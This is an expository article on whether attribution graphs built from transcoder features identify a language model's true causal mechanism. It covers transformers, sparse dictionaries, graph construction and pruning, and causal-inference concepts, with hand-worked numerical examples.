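# When attribution graphs over learned features identify the true causal mechanism

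## Networks, features and causal models

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one output. Its nodes are features, which are units that a second, sparser model learns from the first model's activity, and each edge is weighted by how strongly one node contributed to another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), extending work by Dunefsky and colleagues. In one of their examples, an 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features that promote their initial letters, and from those features to the output.

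Those features belong to a replacement for parts of the network, which can reach the same output by different steps. It is a causal question whether the graph shows a mechanism that the underlying model (the trained network under study) uses. Stating that question precisely requires terms from neural network research and causal inference.

### Inside a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the language for describing this computation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. The stream itself does no processing.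 Each layer reads from it through a linear map, performs a computation and adds the result back, so a late layer can use what a much earlier one wrote.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. It computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, and it copies a linear function of the information at the weighted positions to the current position. Elhage and colleagues call the part that computes the weights the QK circuit and the part that determines the copied content the OV circuit. In a one-layer model, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what the OV circuit copies from "keep" does not depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". Attribution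 graphs rely on the same split, because once the attention patterns from one run are recorded and held fixed, everything else the heads do is linear.

MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and writes to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, a linear map converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

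### Why neurons make poor units

Most neurons do not stand for a single thing, which makes them poorly suited to be the nodes in a diagram of the computation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which each neuron in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

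The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in small networks that compressed a list of properties into a shorter vector and then reconstructed the list. The networks kept only the most important properties, one per dimension, when the properties were present most of the time, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when the properties were rare.

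*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two properties, each independently present with probability p, are encoded in a single number. The first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first property and a negative value the second. The reading is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to give 0, the same value as when neither is present. If p is 0.05, this happens on one input in 400. At that probability, a ReLU readout captures about 95 per cent of the variance of each property. The best linear readout captures half, however rare the properties are.

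A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties are stored on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties. The directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues give another case, a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each with a different correct next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one property and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

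Sparse features are meant to replace these mixed units with cleaner ones. Bricken and colleagues approximate an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. Nearly all the f's should be zero at any one time. To find the directions they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rebuilds an activation from a few active features, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. Their dictionaries (a dictionary is the full set of features from one training run) ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they argue that the typical feature is interpretable.

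Attribution graphs use transcoders, which are related to SAEs and predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A feature here is a learned unit that is active on few inputs, reads one direction of the model's activations, and writes to one or more others. It need not match a property that the network represents. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

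### Causal models

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines causal inference as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. It requires assumptions that the study of associations does not. One standard framework is the structural causal model, which *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) describes in full. The model consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable that depends on others in the set, and a directed graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The equations run only from cause to effect, so if symptoms depend on disease, rearranging the algebra does not make disease depend on symptoms.

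Suppose a school records three things about each pupil: hours of tutoring, hours of independent practice, and exam marks. To keep the arithmetic simple, rescale each to have mean zero and variance one, and let the equations be

practice = 0.5 × tutoring + other causes

marks = −0.2 × tutoring + 0.8 × practice + other causes

Tutoring leads pupils to practise more, which raises their marks, but tutoring also tires them a little. Practice is a mediator, a variable on a path from cause to effect. Family income raises both tutoring and marks, so it is a confounder, a common cause of two variables. It is latent because the school does not record it. We assume it contributes 0.3 to the correlation between tutoring and marks.

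An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. It replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged, which removes the arrows pointing into the variable from the graph. For example, if the school assigned tutoring by lottery, family income would no longer influence who received it. The total effect of tutoring is the change in marks when an intervention raises tutoring by one unit and practice responds, which is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The direct effect is the change in marks when a second intervention also holds practice fixed, which is −0.2.

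The correlation is different again, because it equals the sum of the contributions of all the open paths between two variables, including the path through family income: −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5. This follows from Sewall Wright's path-tracing rules, which Pearl explains in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*. Comparing pupils who happen to practise equally does not recover the direct effect either. The slope within such groups is 0.1, which has the wrong sign, because the pupils' family incomes still differ.

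Now consider a rival model in which family income plays no part and tutoring does no harm.

| | With family income | Without family income |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of tutoring on marks | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Effect through practice | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total effect | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of family income | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correlation of tutoring and marks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of practice and marks | 0.85 | 0.85 |

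Both models also imply a correlation of 0.5 between tutoring and practice. If all the other causes follow a normal distribution, the two models cannot be distinguished using school records, however many are collected, even though tutoring itself helps in one model and harms in the other.

Pearl calls a quantity identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of the data also give the same value for the quantity. The direct effect of tutoring is not identifiable by this definition. It becomes identifiable if the school assumes that no latent confounder exists, but the resulting answer of 0.1 is wrong if family income does matter. A lottery would distinguish the two models, because they predict different total effects. For learned features, the evidence and assumptions need to fix the answer only up to differences declared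 harmless, such as the order in which the features are listed or the scale on which they are measured.

### Three meanings of faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" has three senses in research on attribution graphs, and a small change to the school example shows how they differ. If we leave out family income and the tiring effect of tutoring strengthens to −0.4, the direct path exactly offsets the path through practice. Tutoring and marks are then uncorrelated, although tutoring influences marks in two ways.

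Causal faithfulness is the assumption that real effects do not cancel so exactly that they leave no statistical trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) cites a proof that, in linear models, the coefficients that violate the assumption form a set of measure zero. Since coefficients can still take those values, the entry treats the assumption as a methodological principle rather than a law about causes.

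A circuit faithfulness score measures how well a chosen part of a graph reproduces the model's output when researchers ablate everything outside that part (for instance, by setting it to zero or to its average) or replace it with something else. In the altered school, setting tutoring to its average for every pupil changes no marks, so a subgraph that leaves out tutoring gets a perfect score.

That subgraph lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which requires a replacement to respond to interventions as the underlying model does. Raising tutoring by one unit while holding practice fixed lowers marks by 0.4 in the school but does not change them in the subgraph. Ameisen and colleagues need the concept because they correct their replacement for each prompt so that its activations and outputs exactly match those of the underlying model. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence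 of a shared mechanism. They compare the corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. The survey by Shi and colleagues also puts preserved behaviour and mechanistic faithfulness on separate levels of its scale of claims, and reserves the higher level for accounts that correctly predict the results of new interventions.

### What a known network leaves open

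A trained network is a structural causal model. Its variables are activations, its equations are the layer formulas with the learned weights filled in, and its graph runs from the input tokens to the logits. The difficulties in the school example do not arise here, because every cause is recorded and a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the same prompt. Every direct and total effect among the activations can therefore be calculated.

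The choice of variables remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a cause is direct only relative to a list of variables, and that adding a mediator to the list can make it indirect. If practice is removed from the original school's records, the direct effect of tutoring changes from −0.2 to 0.2, even though nothing about the pupils has changed.

Transformers allow many such choices. Elhage and colleagues (2021) observed that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates, a and b, and its output is a + b. In these coordinates, the output has two causes, each with an effect of 1. If the layer is instead described by the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, the output has one cause, s, and d has no effect.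 Both descriptions give the right output for every input. They also give the right result for every intervention, provided it is translated between them. Setting a to zero in the first description, for instance, means changing s and d together in the second. The equations alone therefore do not determine whether the output has one cause or two.

A poor choice of variables can also suggest causal connections that do not exist. If three quantities are independent, the sum of the first two will still correlate with the sum of the last two, because both sums include the second quantity, but neither sum causes the other. Two polysemantic neurons can correlate in a similar way when both respond to the same feature.

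MLP neurons are plausible candidates for the natural variables because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but a single neuron can respond to both citations and Korean text. Researchers therefore learn new variables, using sparsity to guide the choice. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, an SAE finds a sparse basis that reconstructs the training activations well, but this alone does not establish that the basis is unique. Transcoders depart further from the original network because they also replace the MLP's equations with approximate ones. An attribution graph built on transcoder features identifies a mechanism only if the evidence favours its variables and arrows over those from another, equally accurate dictionary.

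## How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues first train a transcoder, whose features serve as the variables of the attribution graph. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers and correct the substitute so that it matches the underlying model on a single chosen prompt. They then calculate the effects between the features active on that prompt, which become the graph's arrows, and prune the graph to a readable size.

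### From autoencoders to transcoders

SAEs and transcoders both multiply an input vector x by an encoder matrix, apply a nonlinearity that leaves most entries at zero, and multiply the result by a decoder matrix. They differ only in their training target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct x, while a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from x, so a trained transcoder can be used in place of the layer.

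Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up this idea, which others had proposed but not explored, and worked out how to trace circuits with it. Their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + b′

where z holds the feature activations. Row i of E is the encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when feature i is active, and column i of D is the decoder vector dᵢ, which is what the feature writes. Training minimises

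‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP output and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance.

SAEs make it harder to trace how one feature affects another across an MLP layer. If one SAE feature reads the stream before the layer and another reads it afterwards, the first affects the second through all the layer's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A researcher can calculate the derivative of the second feature with respect to the first, but it depends on which neurons are active, so it changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. From that input alone, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it.

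With transcoders, no neurons stand between the features. Feature i adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, the stream carries it forward unchanged, and a later feature j takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ. The contribution of i to j's preactivation (its value before the nonlinearity) is therefore

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor varies with the input, while the second is fixed once training ends. The preactivation of feature j is a linear function of the activations of earlier features, but its activation is not, because each feature applies a ReLU to its preactivation.

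The transcoder only approximates the MLP, so using it could have reduced accuracy or interpretability. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity and on preserving the model's predictions. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

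### The cross-layer transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the layer at which they read. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the true output of that layer's MLP, the CLT computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

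ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so features from layers 1 to 5 jointly predict the MLP output of layer 5.

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss:

L_MSE = Σ over layers ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

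L_sparsity = λ × Σ over layers ℓ and features i of tanh(c × ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ × aᵢ(ℓ))

Here dᵢ(ℓ) is all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer ℓ joined end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the sparsity loss roughly counts the active features, whereas the penalty of Dunefsky and colleagues keeps growing as activations get stronger. The formula includes the decoder length because otherwise a feature with tiny activations and a very long decoder vector would incur almost no penalty.

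Both losses depend only on activations recorded from ordinary text. They don't compare how the CLT and the MLPs respond to interventions, or require a feature to write at the layer where the network does the corresponding computation.

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for their 18-layer model. The largest had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent and an average of 88 active features per token. A dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model, had an error of 21.7 per cent and 235 active features per token.

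CLTs take a lot of compute to train because of their extra decoder vectors. In a model with L layers, a CLT has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours.

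### Two replacement models

The replacement model is the underlying model with the MLP output at each layer ℓ replaced by the CLT's reconstruction, ŷ(ℓ). Attention runs as usual. Errors compound across layers because the CLT was trained on the underlying model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer after the first receives inputs that contain the errors of earlier layers.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the most likely next tokens of the replacement model and the underlying model. They used prompts on which the underlying model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, to exclude trivial predictions. With the largest 18-layer CLT, the top tokens agreed on about 50 per cent of these prompts. On the other half, the features alone led to a different token, so the replacement model is a poor basis for explaining the underlying model's choice.

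They therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt. They run the underlying model on the prompt, record its activations, and make three changes to the replacement model:

- They freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values, so each head copies from the same positions in the same proportions whatever happens to the features.
- They freeze the normalisation denominators. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it, and this number becomes a constant.
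- They add an error vector, ε(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), to the reconstructed MLP output at every layer and token position. It holds whatever the features failed to reconstruct on this prompt.

The only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds. All activations and logits now exactly match the underlying model's. But the local replacement model leaves out why a head attended where it did, and it treats the errors as constants with no causes.

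### Nodes and edges

The graph has a node for each token's embedding (its initial vector), each active feature at each token position, each error vector, and each of the most likely output tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source implementation that includes the ten most likely output tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95 per cent of the probability.

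The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is a virtual weight, so called because no single parameter of the network holds it. It is

w(s→t) = Σ over layers ℓ of dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

where dₛ(ℓ) now means the decoder vector that s uses to write to layer ℓ. The sum runs from the source's own layer to the last layer before the target reads. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that converts a change in the stream where s writes into the resulting change where t reads.

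Ameisen and colleagues calculate J on the underlying model with stopped gradients, which means that the software treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants when it differentiates. The remaining routes from s to t run along the residual stream and through the attention heads' OV circuits, and J is the sum over all of them. A step along the stream leaves a vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight. If s and t are at the same position and no head connects them, w is a sum of dot products between decoder and encoder vectors, as in the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues. Because the MLP outputs count as constants, an effect of s on t through a third feature appears as a path of two edges and is not part of the edge from s to t.

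Embedding and error nodes have no activation or decoder, so the formula uses their own vectors in place of aₛdₛ. For a logit, it replaces the encoder vector with the direction used to compute the token's score.

It follows that a feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges. In the local replacement model, the stream at any point is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and error vectors, each of which has arrived by linear steps. The target takes the dot product of this sum with its encoder vector, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

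hₜ = Σ over sources s of edge(s→t)

The edges into a node account for its whole preactivation, apart from a constant if the transcoders have bias terms, and one backward pass through the model gives all of these edges. The decomposition is exact only for the local replacement model, and a different dictionary would give a different decomposition that is equally exact.

### A graph worked by hand

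In a small example, a two-layer model processes a one-token prompt. Feature F1 reads at layer 1 and F2 at layer 2, each with a threshold of 1. The CLT reconstructs the second MLP output perfectly but leaves an error at the first. The virtual weights are 0.5 from F1 to F2, −0.5 from F1 to the logit and 1.5 from F2 to the logit. F1 writes to both MLP outputs. Its weight to the logit combines both writes, but only the first write can reach F2.

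The table gives the edge weights. The number in brackets is the edge's share of the target's total input, ignoring signs.

| Source | To F1 | To F2 | To the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4 (1.00) | 1 (0.25) | 0 (0.00) |
| F1 | | 4 × 0.5 = 2 (0.50) | 4 × −0.5 = −2 (0.20) |
| Error node | | 1 (0.25) | 2 (0.20) |
| F2 | | | 4 × 1.5 = 6 (0.60) |
| Sum of edges | 4 | 4 | 6 |

F1 receives 4 from the token, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 4. F2 receives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and is also active at 4. The logit is −2 + 2 + 6 = 6.

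To measure how much a node matters over all paths, Ameisen and colleagues put the shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A holds the strengths of single edges, A² those of two-edge paths, and so on, where the strength of a path is the product of its shares. The influence matrix adds them all up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Three paths lead from the token to the logit in the example. The path through F1 alone has strength 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, the path through F2 alone has 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the path through both has 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the token's influence is 0.65. By the same method, the influence of F2 is 0.6, that of F1 is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and that of the error node is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35.

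Shares of signed values would be hard to define because inputs that cancel can sum to zero. Absolute values avoid this, but influence then differs from net effect. Setting F1 to zero in the local replacement model lowers F2 to 2 and the logit from 6 to 5. Removing the error node instead lowers F2 to 3 and the logit to 2.5. F1 has more influence than the error node, but removing it changes the logit less (by 1 rather than 3.5) because its direct effect of −2 offsets most of its effect of +3 through F2.

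Two scores summarise how much of the graph the features explain. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the logit that starts at tokens rather than at error nodes, which is 0.65 in the example. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the logit. That fraction is 1 for F1, 0.75 for F2 and 0.8 for the logit. With weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 1, the completeness score is 1.75 ÷ 2.1 = 0.83. It is higher than the replacement score because an input from a feature counts in full, even if that feature's own activity comes partly from errors.

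### Pruning

About a hundred features are active at each token position in a real graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by their influence on the logits and keep the top ones that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They then rank the remaining edges by their share multiplied by the influence of their target, and keep those that account for about 98 per cent. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand to balance keeping important paths against readability, and describe the choice as arbitrary.

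Pruning lowers the scores because removed nodes count as errors. Removing F1 from the hand-worked graph would cut the replacement score from 0.65 to 0.15, since the only explained path left would run from the token through F2. Completeness would fall from 0.83 to 0.47. Real graphs contain many features with small effects, so pruning lowers their scores much less. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95 per cent left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default of 80 per cent left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and 70 per cent left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. In general, Ameisen and colleagues could remove about nine nodes in ten with a 20 per cent loss of completeness.

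The sparsity penalty in training also affects the size of the graph. In a 2025 review of replications by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues varied both the penalty and the pruning threshold. They estimate that a graph of a given size gets the best replacement score when the transcoder has 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph and pruning removes the rest. Two researchers can therefore produce graphs of the same size with different nodes.

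A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes. In the graph for the "DAG" acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit because all three promote the same later features. They also tried clustering, but no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagrams in their paper show selected supernodes. They chose not to score these diagrams, which often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts of the computation.

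### How well the replacement fits

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for dictionaries of 10 million features:

| | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PLT | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so errors supply about a fifth of the weighted input in both graphs. The large gap in replacement scores is probably related to path length. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from errors, a path of two steps retains 0.8² = 0.64 of its influence and a path of four steps retains 0.8⁴ = 0.41. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. Much of the CLT's advantage may therefore come from shorter paths rather than from explaining each step better.

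Across their evaluation prompts, Ameisen and colleagues gained more from switching from PLTs to CLTs than from any other change in method. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs also generally beat PLTs on GPT-2, even when both had similar numbers of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried to improve a variant of the PLT by training its replacement model to match GPT-2's output probabilities. The divergence between the two models' probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the underlying model's outputs more closely while its features account for less of the graph.

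### Open tools and dictionaries

Anthropic did not release the CLTs for its own models, but other researchers can apply the method to open models. Hanna and colleagues wrote the circuit-tracer library, which builds, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions on features. It works with transcoders from any training library. The website Neuronpedia lets people do the same without programming, and its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' review.

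The documentation of *circuit-tracer* gives the following dictionaries as available in 2026. The sizes of the underlying models are in parameters.

| Underlying model | PLT | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Yes, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope | Two, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion) | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion) | Yes | No |
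| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | No | Yes |

Researchers who want a different dictionary can train their own. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a library for training CLTs, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present another in *CLT-Forge*. They took 17 hours on eight H100 processors to train a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2. They also tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so reconstruction error remains the training target.

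Some newer graphs include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the research group OpenMOSS added sparse attention features to the transcoders, and that Neuronpedia now generates such graphs for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. These graphs include information on why an attention feature attends from one position to another.

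### Why an exact match is not evidence

The local replacement model matches the underlying model on its prompt because of how the error vectors are defined. For any reconstruction ŷ,

ŷ + ε = ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

This holds however good or bad the dictionary is. A CLT with random weights would match exactly, and so would one whose features never activate, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output.

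A low replacement score can reveal a CLT whose features never activate, because only the tokens' direct edges to the logit would raise the score. But a graph can also score well and show the wrong mechanism. Suppose an MLP outputs 3u, where u is one coordinate of the residual stream, and another coordinate v happens to equal u on this prompt. If both are 2, the MLP outputs 6. A transcoder that computes 3v also outputs 6, with no error, so this layer doesn't lower the replacement or completeness score. Yet the graph has an arrow from v, which the MLP does not use. If a researcher sets only u to 0, the MLP's output drops to 0 while the transcoder's stays at 6.

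The mistake would cause a reconstruction error on any text where u and v differ, and training on that text would push the transcoder towards u. Training on varied text therefore makes this kind of substitution less likely, but it cannot correct the transcoder if u and v always go together in that text. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by perturbing features in the underlying model.

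## When a mechanism counts as identified

A hypothesis drawn from an attribution graph may concern the local replacement model, the underlying model, or an algorithm that the underlying model carries out. From the graph for the "DAG" acronym, a researcher could draw any of these conclusions:

- In the local replacement model, the features for "digital" activate features that promote the letter D.
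- The same influence exists in the underlying model, along the directions that those features read and write.
- The underlying model forms acronyms by picking out the first letter of each word and joining the letters in order.

The claim about the local replacement model follows from arithmetic, since the edges into each feature add up to its preactivation. The claim about the underlying model can still be false, as it was for the transcoder that read v where the MLP read u. The claim about an algorithm does not refer to features, so it could still be true under a different dictionary. It could also be false even if every edge were right, for instance if the features that promote D responded to a few common words rather than to initial letters in general.

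### Estimands and equivalence classes

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state such claims in the language of causal inference, which means naming an estimand and an intervention class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the claim about the underlying model, it might be the drop in the logit for "DAG" when a researcher removes the "digital" features from that model's activations. The intervention class is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. A researcher might set a feature to zero, double it, or give it the value it has on another prompt, and a graph may predict the results of some of these interventions but not others.

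An equivalence class is a set of explanations that we cannot tell apart with the available evidence. The two models of the school belong to one class when the school's records are the only evidence, but a lottery separates them. Joshi and colleagues give the physical example of a magnetised iron filing, which looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, so an observer needs a magnet to distinguish them. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every explanation within a class and different values for different classes.

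How much the explanations in a class may differ depends on what they are used for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs a representation identified only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to the activations, may need only the right group of dimensions, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual dimensions. An attribution graph also needs individual features because it gives each one its own node, so only their order and scale can vary harmlessly.

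### Pearl's ladder

Pearl's ladder ranks causal questions by the evidence they require. Claims about the acronym graph can fall on any of its rungs:

| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | The feature is active when the prompt contains "digital" |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Removing the feature makes correct acronyms less likely across a set of prompts |
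| Counterfactual | On this input, would changing A have changed B? | Without the feature, the model would not have written "DAG" here |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not settle questions on a higher rung. Researchers train transcoders on recorded activations, so the choice of features begins with association alone. A graph's edges are effects of interventions in the local replacement model, so interventional evidence about the underlying model has to come from experiments on that model.

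Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Unlike a pupil's school year, a network's run on a prompt can be repeated, so a researcher can find out what the network would have output if one activation had been different. It is harder to find out what it would have output if it had not recognised the word "digital", because the answer depends on which change to the activations counts as not recognising it.

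In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung of the language reporting it. About half the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported, though this figure depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs. They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings. In a common case, an experiment shows that intervening on some components is sufficient to change the output, but the paper may then call them "the" circuit, which implies that no others would suffice.

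### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides a test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work on causal models by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. The test treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, and uses a translation T that turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Every intervention i on the network that the test covers has a counterpart i′ in the algorithm, and the two must satisfy

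T(network after i) = algorithm after i′

Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

A network small enough to check completely has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

One candidate algorithm computes "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ and x₂", and outputs 1 if the OR is true and the AND is false. Under the translation, OR is true when h₁ is above 0, AND is true when h₂ is 1, and the output is 1 when y is above 0.5. The table lists every combination of values that the two neurons take on real inputs.

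| h₁ | h₂ | How it arises | y | Translated output | OR | AND | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Input 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Input 01 or 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Input 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Intervention | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Intervention | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Intervention | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The translated output equals the algorithm's output in every row, so the algorithm passes.

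Now consider an algorithm that counts the ones and outputs 1 if the count is one. The value of h₁ equals the count on all four inputs. If we take h₁ to store the count, the algorithm fits recordings of ordinary runs but fails when a researcher changes h₁. For example, if the researcher runs the network on input 10 and sets h₁ to 2, y becomes 2, which translates to an output of 1, but the algorithm outputs 0 when its count is set to 2. The algorithm would pass if the translation located the count in both neurons together and the researcher always replaced both at once, because then the combinations in the last three rows would never occur.

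A third algorithm computes "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁", and outputs 1 if either is true. The hidden neurons have the same values on inputs 01 and 10, so no translation of those neurons can recover the two intermediate results. All three algorithms give the same output for every input, and only the network's internal states distinguish them.

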